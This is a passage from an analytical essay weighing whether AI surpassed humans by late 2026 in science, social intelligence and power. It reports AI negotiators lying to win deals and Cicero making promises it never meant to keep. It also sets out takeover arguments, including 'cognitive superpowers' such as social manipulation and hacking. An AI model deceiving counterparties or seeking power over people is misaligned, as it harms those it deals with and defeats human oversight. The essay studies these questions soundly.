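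A tie with ten professionals is impressive, but it doesn't greatly surpass them. These contests also mostly test judgement about world events, which is only part of what scientists mean by prediction. AlphaFold surpassed every human expert years ago at one narrow scientific task, predicting the shapes of proteins.

Few forecasters expected the Riemann proof so soon. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in about 2035, and Tao had recently suggested "maybe 2050". Mowshowitz credits two people who did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet that a proof would come by the end of 2026, and he won $200. In July, a user called Myk posted an imagined future in which the hypothesis was proved on 21 November 2026, one day after the real announcement. Mowshowitz also reports that Claude, asked about a 40-day period, gave the proof a 0.05% chance and called anything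 above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". One surprise can't show that a forecaster is bad, since unlikely things happen, but Claude was plainly too confident.

Scientists also have to handle situations they haven't been prepared for. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

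The setup therefore changed the same model's score by almost 30 points. Whether Astra matches people on this test depends on whether the adapted software counts as part of the AI or as outside help. Even the perfect score can't show that Astra learns better than people, because people could already solve all the puzzles.

### Experimenting

On 9 September 2026, the first patient received a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. The company says in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that no drug found with generative AI had reached Phase 3 before. This phase is usually the last large test in patients before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

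Thinking faster would hardly shorten those years. Doctors have to find enough people with the disease, treat them long enough to see whether their lungs do better than other patients', and watch for side effects that may take months to appear. Regulators then have to review the results.

Better reasoning could also save time by reducing the number of drugs that fail. Suppose one in ten drugs passes its trials, and an AI could choose candidates well enough that half passed. A company would then need to test an average of two drugs for each success instead of ten, though testing each one would take as long as before. We can't yet tell from rentosertib whether AI has this advantage, because human chemists have taken many drugs to Phase 3, and some of those failed there.

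### The dispute of 22 November

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk wrote on X that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed everyone to the Singularity, according to Mint. He did not define the term, but he seems to treat one supreme intellectual feat as enough, while nearly every definition also requires breadth. His standard also makes the date of arrival depend on which feat people admire most, and many people once considered chess the highest achievement of human intelligence.

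Alexandr Wang of Meta made a more careful argument on the same day. He thinks that AI already had the raw intelligence for everyday engineering and business when it mastered a hard school mathematics competition in late 2024, and that its proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows it has enough for nearly every major field. In the post that Hindustan Times quotes, Wang writes that models still needed specialist knowledge, context and practical know-how to do well elsewhere, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

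This assumes that fields can be ranked by how much intelligence they demand, so that a mind that masters the hardest has enough for the rest. Human experience gives little support for this, since many brilliant mathematicians would make poor diplomats. The outthinking criterion also measures a mind's performance in each field, whatever the reason for it. An AI that lacks the know-how to run a laboratory doesn't yet outthink the people who have it, even if know-how is easier to acquire than genius.

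Eliezer Yudkowsky's narrower claim is easier to defend. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. A model can make thousands of attempts at an argument in Lean, which checks each one, but there is no similarly quick test for a drug or a peace treaty. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

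Yann LeCun answered Musk by pointing to tasks that most people find easy. He wrote that AI has billions of hours of driving data, but there is still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". His standard combines breadth with speed of learning, much like the measure he and his coauthors had proposed earlier in the year.

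NDTV (2026) collected three replies from other users:

- The 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is true, and it makes the figure of 20 hours misleading. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, so a car with a billion hours of data has had 10,000 times as much experience.
- Superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying customers. A car can be safer than people on the roads it serves and still be unable to drive everywhere, so this answers a different question from LeCun's. It does weaken any suggestion that machines can't drive well.
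- LeCun sounds like the people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". This is a good reason to expect the weakness to disappear, but it doesn't show that it has disappeared already.

LeCun's examples count against Musk's claim only if superintelligence has to include physical skill. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, so an AI could qualify as an ASI on their scale without any physical skill. But learning to drive also takes perception and judgement, which are harder to dismiss as merely physical.

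Aaronson took a position between the two in September, before the Riemann proof. He thinks the Singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads his own dishwasher, but doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He also complains about people who dismiss each feat once AI achieves it and then ask for a harder one. That is a fair warning to sceptics, but LeCun can reply that engineers were promising self-driving cars long before anyone expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

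### Which thresholds has AI reached?

Only in proving theorems is there a strong case that AI has passed the best individual.

| Part of science | Highest level with good evidence, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Above the best individual, at least with expert guidance |
| Forming hypotheses | Specialist level in mathematics, unclear elsewhere |
| Predicting events | Level with a team of ten professionals |
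| Learning new tasks | Human level on ARC-AGI-3, but only with the adapted setup |
| Explaining | Below a good specialist |
| Experimenting | Too little evidence to rate |
| Choosing questions | Too little evidence to rate |

On this evidence, Morris and colleagues could reasonably call AI superhuman at mathematical proof. It doesn't yet meet Bostrom's standard for science as a whole, because a mind that "vastly outperforms" scientists would have to be far ahead of them at most of what they do. An AI that is brilliant at proving theorems but bad at explaining them is closer to one of Schneider's savant systems.

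It is harder to say whether AI has also passed the much higher DeepMind threshold in mathematics. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, which suggests that the test's tens of thousands of experts would not have proved it in their ten years. But on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of his own after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, finds it credible and sees no major gaps, though Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If the draft is right, one person came close to doing in 12 years what Claude and Alpöge did in six weeks, and a large, well-coordinated group might have done it in ten years.

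## Do machines already surpass humans in social intelligence and judgement?

Bostrom's 1997 definition requires social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. Social intelligence includes understanding what others think and feel, persuading them, negotiating with them, and earning their trust or leading them. Researchers usually test understanding with written questions, persuasion by asking people's opinions before and after a conversation, negotiation by the value of the deal, and trust by whether people follow advice.

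By late 2026, AI had outdone some of the world's best debaters at changing strangers' minds in text chats. It negotiated about as well as trained business students, or somewhat better. Its understanding of people was uneven, and there was little evidence about whether it could lead them. Wisdom is harder to assess, because psychologists disagree about what it is.

### Reading beliefs and feelings

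Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five standard tests. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about what to do, such as when a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting.

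The models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average, and two scored more than two above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a score one standard deviation above average is higher than about 84% of people's, and a score two above is higher than about 98%. These models date from around the end of 2024, so current ones may well do better.

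The human scores came from earlier studies of 112 to 200 people each, mostly students and online workers, so we can't use them to judge how the models compare with a good therapist. Also, a perfect score only means complete agreement with the experts or psychological theories that determine the correct answers, so a mind that understood emotions better than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

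The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, since several of the tests are available online. A second experiment makes memorization a less likely explanation. ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people each took both versions of one test. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. However, ChatGPT-4 also wrote the answer key, and on the test of mixed emotions the human average fell from 68% to 47%, either because the new questions were harder or because some of the "correct" answers were wrong.

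Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In a classic test, Anna puts some chocolate in a drawer, and Ben moves it to a cupboard while she is out. To predict that Anna will look in the drawer, you have to keep her belief separate from what you know. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on ToMBench, a set of such tasks that also includes spotting social blunders. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *CogToM* (2026) tested 22 models, including the newer GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task and found persistent weaknesses on some of those tasks.

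Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine models that can process images two tasks from psychology. In the first, a "director" who can't see everything on a set of shelves asks for an object, and the player has to ignore objects hidden from the director. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, they failed to do this on 78% of trials, a self-centred mistake much like the one children make. Letting them reason before answering fixed this for several models. The second task shows moving triangles that most adults describe as if they had intentions, such as coaxing or tricking each other. The models attributed fewer intentions to the triangles than typical adults do. No model was closest to typical adults on both tasks.

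Hidden feelings are especially difficult for language models to recognise. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 480 items in English and Chinese. No model recognised more than about 38% of the hidden emotions in English. In one example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt hurt, but the correct answer was dissatisfaction.

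A model that recognises feelings well may still respond to them badly. GPT-5 had the second-best average on the questions with right answers, but in open conversation it ranked last of nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. When a woman said her husband had come late and without a gift to their candlelit anniversary dinner, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered several solutions. Doubao, a Chinese model with a mediocre test score, spoke about how it must have felt to force a smile through dinner.

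### Persuading strangers

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 short debates in which 900 people argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of winning people over than a human opponent without them. This means that when the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the details, its odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could have been chance. The same information did not measurably help human debaters.

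The original article concluded that personal details had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. GPT-4 with the details still beat the human debaters, but its advantage over GPT-4 without them was not statistically significant (P = 0.07, corrected from 0.04).

A much larger study suggests that personal details matter little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point, on average, on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.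 The study compared the models with a control group, not with human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether models persuade better than people do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison so far, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

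| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than 1.5 times as much as the elite debaters did before coaching. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had a higher estimated individual effect than the AI. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

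The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was exactly level with the coached debaters, who were some of the world's best. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive both people and AIs were. The AI's advantage is therefore closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence, though only in one narrow skill.

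The rules may have exaggerated the gap. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, though a real campaigner can do both. The persuaders also worked alone. A team of 20 debaters could look up and write far more in 95 seconds than one person could, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat the large groups of experts in the DeepMind definition.

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline might not matter to a campaign that needs votes next week, but it would matter to someone trying to change a person's outlook permanently.

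### Negotiating

Negotiation is easier to score because a deal has a value to each side. Suppose a seller could get $100,000 elsewhere and a buyer could get an equally good property for $120,000. Any price in between benefits both, and the $20,000 difference is the "pie" they split. At $108,000, the seller gets 40% and the buyer gets 60%.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 bargain over the price of a property with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. GPT-5 won 60.3% of the surplus in the 68 sessions they analysed. The students always played the seller, so part of GPT-5's lead may have come from the buyer's role being easier.

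A job offer is more complicated, because the two sides can increase the total value they share by trading salary against a start date or location. In 40 of these negotiations, with roles assigned at random, the students got 53.8% and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The students had just been coached for this kind of task, while GPT-5 had extra software to help it plan. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which students at this level did about as well as professional negotiators, so they are a fairly strong human baseline, though not the best humans.

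Two copies of GPT-5 also worked well together. In another job negotiation, they achieved an average of 96% of the maximum possible joint value, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of students. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80%, so this skill varies a lot between models.

Knowing what the other side wants doesn't always help an AI get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave AI negotiators information about their partners' preferences. The models understood it early and accurately, but often made concessions without getting anything they valued in return. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. The gap between understanding a partner and negotiating well is a good reason to test the two skills separately.

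People and machines can also get similar results by different methods. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with several models in trading games. Each group earned about the same total, but the models made more conservative offers. An earlier version of the paper adds that people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. This difference matters to someone who uses an AI to bargain for them, because they may care how it treats the other side as well as what it gains. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers.

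### Earning trust and leading

Zhu and colleagues used AI judges to look for lies in negotiations between models. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40% and Grok-4 about 11%. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the gains, while those with a better reputation tended to get less. This is a weakness in a test that scores single deals, because a negotiator who lies to win one deal may lose the next, and a good reputation is most useful when the same people meet again.

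The board game Diplomacy comes closer to testing trust. Seven players compete for control of Europe and make private agreements that nobody has to keep. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that, in games between people, winners used tactics such as building rapport, explaining their reasoning and discussing moves more often than losers did. The tactics may not have caused the wins, because a player in a strong position has more people to talk to.

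In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the best-known AI to play Diplomacy in ordinary language. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, mainly through strategy, but it was weak at persuasion and deception. *AI Deception* (2023) describes its attempts to deceive, including promises it never intended to keep and a message, sent after a ten-minute breakdown, implying that it had been away because of a girlfriend. Conversation could be a handicap for early general-purpose models. OpenAI's o1 played Diplomacy worse when negotiation was allowed, according to *SPIN-Bench* (2025).

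Researchers can also test trust by giving people an adviser who is sometimes wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions after a person or an AI had argued for a particular answer. Advisers defended randomly assigned answers, and human advisers argued against their own first answer in 48% of trials. This design separates trust in the adviser from the quality of the advice. But someone who follows a bad adviser is too trusting, so people may trust an AI more than a person without good reason.

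None of these experiments tests leadership. A fair test might assign some teams to an AI and others to good human managers for a year, then compare the teams' work, how many people left and whether those who stayed would choose the same boss again. The AI might do worse only because people resented working for a machine, but that would still count against it under a definition based on performance.

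### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests involve strangers who meet once. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that an AI that beats a stranger may not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts. A friend of 20 years may be able to change your mind with one sentence because she knows which one to use. An AI with a long memory of its user might develop a similar advantage, but a 14-minute chat can't show whether it would.

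The experiments also remove most of the accountability that people normally have. A lawyer can lose her licence for reckless advice, but a debater in an anonymous chat has little to lose, and the AI has no career. People may be right to trust an adviser more when the adviser would suffer for being wrong. A company could provide some of that assurance by promising to pay for its AI's mistakes.

Physical presence may matter less for persuasion than one might expect. The 2026 persuasion paper cites recent research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. But sitting with a frightened patient is different from persuading someone, and video messages are a poor way to test how much presence matters there.

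A deeper objection is that a high score may not show understanding. A model could learn which answers usually follow certain kinds of story without grasping why the characters act as they do. The usual reply is that the outthinking criterion concerns performance. If an AI comforts people, predicts what they will do and settles their arguments more reliably than humans do, it meets the criterion whether or not it feels anything. Schlegel and colleagues make a similar distinction between reasoning correctly about emotions and sharing them. David Pearce, a transhumanist philosopher who thinks superintelligence must include empathy, would want both.

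The reply is right about feelings, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Its example is ExploreToM, a harder set of theory-of-mind tasks on which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did only slightly better than chance. Further training on similar tasks raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but the model could have learned either the skill or only the format. A model that stops succeeding when the story changes is worse at the task itself as well as at understanding. So a performance standard still requires success in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and the uneven results that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that the models they tested didn't meet it.

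### Wisdom and moral advice

Someone can be persuasive and perceptive and still give terrible advice, so wisdom needs separate treatment. A *Summary* on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, lists five competing theories of wisdom and two attempts to combine them. Balance theory defines wisdom as using knowledge and skill for the common good. The Berlin model defines it as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life, and the wise reasoning model defines it as reasoning that suits the context of a social problem.

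Psychologists often measured wisdom by asking people to describe themselves, which encourages flattering answers. Some now ask about a specific event, such as a recent quarrel, and whether the person recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered the other side's view and looked for a compromise. This method would be difficult to adapt for AI because a language model has no quarrels of its own to report and can easily learn to sound humble.

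In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. They think it mainly lacks good metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. For example, if a woman asks whether to lend her savings to her brother, a wise adviser might realise it needs to know whether he has repaid her before. Researchers could test this by leaving out a crucial fact and checking whether the AI asks for it. Forecasting contests test another part of metacognition, knowing how confident to be.

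Research on moral advice has looked at whether people follow it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett reach the conclusion stated in the title, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite the work as evidence that AI can change people's moral views. This shows that AI has influence, but not that it is wise. In the persuasion experiments, people found it hard even to tell true factual claims from false ones, and moral claims are harder to check.

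It is also unclear which human an AI would have to beat, since wisdom has no ranking like the one for chess players. A judge who settles public disputes fairly might come first under balance theory, and a grandmother whom everyone consults about their marriages might come first under the Berlin model. If an AI gave better advice than both of them by the standards of every serious theory, the choice of theory wouldn't matter. But someone would still have to judge the advice, and judges less wise than the AI may underrate advice that is better than any they would have thought of.

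Researchers could follow people for years and compare how their lives went after advice from an AI or from a respected human, which would be a better test than asking which answer sounds wiser. It would work best for questions such as whether to take a job, where most people agree on what a good result is. It would work less well for whether to have a child or leave a religion, because the choice can change what a person values, and people who chose differently may each be glad of their choice.

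## Would a mind that outthinks humans also be able to overpower them?

People can ignore an AI's advice, but the gravest fears about superintelligence concern an AI that acts on plans of its own and that nobody can stop. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about this into three doctrines:

- Dominance: whoever builds ASI first will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
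- Extinction: nobody will keep control of it, and humanity will die out or permanently lose its power over the future.
- Replacement: AI will take over much of the work people do, but it won't let anyone defeat everyone else or bring civilisation to an end.

The dominance and extinction doctrines differ on who would be in charge, but both assume that a superintelligence could overpower the rest of the world. This doesn't follow from the definition, which only describes how well a mind thinks, and many brilliant people have very little power.

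### Bostrom's gorilla argument

Bostrom's case for the link between intelligence and power starts with other animals. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a short summary of his book, contains the whole argument, which has four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals because of their brains. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on us than on them.
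2. A machine superintelligence would surpass people in general intelligence.
3. It could therefore become very powerful.
4. Our fate would then depend on what it did, and so on its goals.

The summary adds that people have one advantage, the first move. Unlike gorillas, which had no say in how humans turned out, engineers can try to choose what a superintelligence will be like. In his earlier paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom concluded that giving a superintelligence "human-friendly motivations" is crucial, because its intellect and the technologies it could develop might make it unstoppable.

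The argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the research institute that Yudkowsky helped to found, quotes Bostrom's remark that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. It might just be superb at IQ tests. Bostrom's book therefore describes six "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8*, a later guide from the same online reading group, lists:

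- Intelligence amplification: improving its own thinking.
- Strategising: reaching distant goals despite opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support and influencing what people do.
- Hacking: breaking into computer systems.
- Technology research: inventing things such as weapons or spacecraft.
- Economic productivity: making money.

A skill is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The imaginary champion system, which outdoes every individual but loses to large organisations, would therefore have none of the six superpowers. So under the looser definitions, a mind could be superintelligent without having any superpowers. It might still acquire some by using one skill to develop others. For example, an AI that was excellent at AI research could use that skill to improve its own social skills.

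### Did intelligence make humans powerful?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. He points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no spectacular gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to us as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have vastly bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

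MIRI replies that machines could have much larger advantages than any animal has over another. They wouldn't need to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over people, since people have one over chimpanzees despite their own many limits. AI scientists who were no better than human ones but thought a million times faster would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But the speedup applies only to thinking, and MIRI concedes that some discoveries might still have to wait for new equipment.

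Another objection is that culture made humans powerful. One participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8* suggests that the decisive change was that humans got better at storing and communicating knowledge. Another argues that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also attribute human power to technology and accumulated knowledge, since our bodies and brains have changed very little.

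This is a good objection to treating power as a simple result of intelligence, since a brilliant engineer alone on an island couldn't build a telephone. But Stone Age people spread across the planet with tools, clothing and fire, which no chimpanzee has done. Machines also don't have to build a culture from nothing, because language models learn from what people have written, and copies of an AI can share what they learn much faster than people can. So the objection improves Bostrom's explanation of why humans dominate gorillas, but it does little to show that a superintelligence would be weak.

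### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Bostrom's argument doesn't specify how a superintelligence would defeat people, but it might hold without that detail. You can be almost sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess, even though you can't list the grandmaster's moves in advance, because that would require playing as well as the grandmaster.

The Elo rating system makes this kind of prediction precise. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

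expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player with a lead of 100 rating points should average 0.64 per game. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−d/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points it is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. The formula uses only the two ratings, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can use it to predict the result as well as someone who does.

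Predicting the outcome does require knowing what the players want. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge's view that once minds surpass ours, "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". This is compatible with the chess example, because we know a chess player is trying to win. If nobody knew a superintelligence's goals, we could predict that it would probably achieve them, but not what the world would look like afterwards.

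The formula is hard to apply to real conflicts. Chess ratings summarise the results of many past games, but people have never fought a superintelligence, so nobody has a value for d.

Chess players start with equal pieces. If a grandmaster had only a king and two pawns, a beginner with a full set would have a good chance of winning. An AI without money, machinery or legal authority would start with a similar handicap against eight billion people who control all of these. We don't know how big a handicap a given lead in intelligence could overcome.

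Luck and hidden information matter too. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who chooses at random will average half the points, however clever the opponent is. Cleverness seems to help more than that in wars and elections, but less than it does in chess.

Outside chess, both people and a superintelligence can also call for help, change the rules or refuse to play, and the superintelligence would probably notice more of the options. The chess example therefore supports only the claim that if the two sides have similar resources and skill matters much more than luck, the smarter side will probably win, even if nobody can foresee how.

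### Authority and cooperation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this way of reasoning misunderstands how people become powerful. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, he argues, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin may have been even more intelligent. If it means skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since physicists don't run the world.

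Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. A president can move armies because millions of people accept the government as legitimate, while a cleverer person without the office can't. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but gained little power from his brilliance and died poor. A country with many people like him, however, was able to build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outwit the world. Kapoor similarly argues, in a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode, that even very capable systems depend on human and institutional choices for real-world power.

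The examples show that brilliance isn't enough, but it may still matter. The ability to judge a situation correctly helps a politician, as do charisma, ambition and luck. Patel's argument is strongest against an AI whose talents are mainly technical. Bostrom's definition requires social skills, so an AI that wrote excellent software but couldn't win anyone's trust wouldn't be a superintelligence.

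A superintelligence also wouldn't have to work alone. A company can run many copies of an AI, which would be more like a country full of Trevithicks than one neglected inventor. Copies might even cooperate better than people do. In his book, Bostrom imagines a group of 100 people in which 60 plan to seize power from the other 40. Each of the 60 has to worry that 35 of them will later turn on the remaining 25. Copies with exactly the same goal wouldn't have this problem, but copies might not share a goal. For example, two copies working for rival companies might have opposite instructions.

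These replies don't fully answer Patel, because authority isn't a skill. If someone far better qualified than the president walked into the White House and started giving orders, nobody would have to obey. An AI, too, would begin with only the authority that people gave it. However, Patel's forecast suggests that people might give it a lot. If automated companies came to run most of the economy, people could lose much of their power without any AI tricking or defeating them.

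### How much room is there above humans?

Narayanan and Kapoor want to discuss power instead of intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a person teamed with a computer can do little better than accept its moves. Human slowness is a great handicap in chess, but they consider it irrelevant in most other areas.

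Elsewhere, they argue, people are often close to the best possible performance because some error is unavoidable. Suppose all the available evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election. The best possible forecaster will say 70%, and the candidate will still lose three times in ten. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise, so a lower score is better. The 70% forecast averages 0.21, and an 80% forecast averages 0.22. Without better evidence, even an unlimited intelligence could therefore improve on the 80% forecast by only 0.01.

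In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted on this basis that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, either at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They acknowledged that both predictions needed some refinement, because people have minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration and limited patience, that a machine could exploit.

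*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says their empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. For forecasting, that claim is premature. The best bots have only matched professional forecasters, which is consistent with the prediction. The prediction will fail if bots clearly outperform the professionals, but Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about the limit if the two remain level for several years.

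The persuasion results are worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI in the 2026 experiments clearly beat elite debaters, so the debaters were nowhere near the limit in text chats. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from speed, so speed mattered in a task that has little in common with chess. But the experiments don't directly refute the narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is hardly acting against your own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people could give up £20.

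Their comparison with AI-assisted people also has a weakness, because it assumes that the AI is helping. In a conflict with a superintelligence, people could rely only on AI systems they trusted, which might be much less capable.

They make a better argument in their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue there that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, external to it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A program that becomes ten times better at diagnosis still can't prescribe medicine if the law requires a doctor's signature. This argument may be less reassuring in a war, and Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis.

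### Does the argument use two notions of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophic risk fails even if superintelligence would be as powerful as Bostrom thinks. They reconstruct it as follows:

- Premise 1: People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
- Premise 2: A mind could have almost any goal, however intelligent it is. Bostrom calls this the "orthogonality thesis".
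- Conclusion: Such an AI would be an existential risk, meaning that it might cause human extinction.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, the broad ability that people have. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term is invalid. For example, it doesn't follow from "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" that rivers have something that lends money.

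Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence throughout. A mind with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so Premise 2 would be doubtful. A purely instrumental mind might never think about anything beyond its task. A Go program, for instance, has no information about the world outside the board and isn't a threat to anyone.

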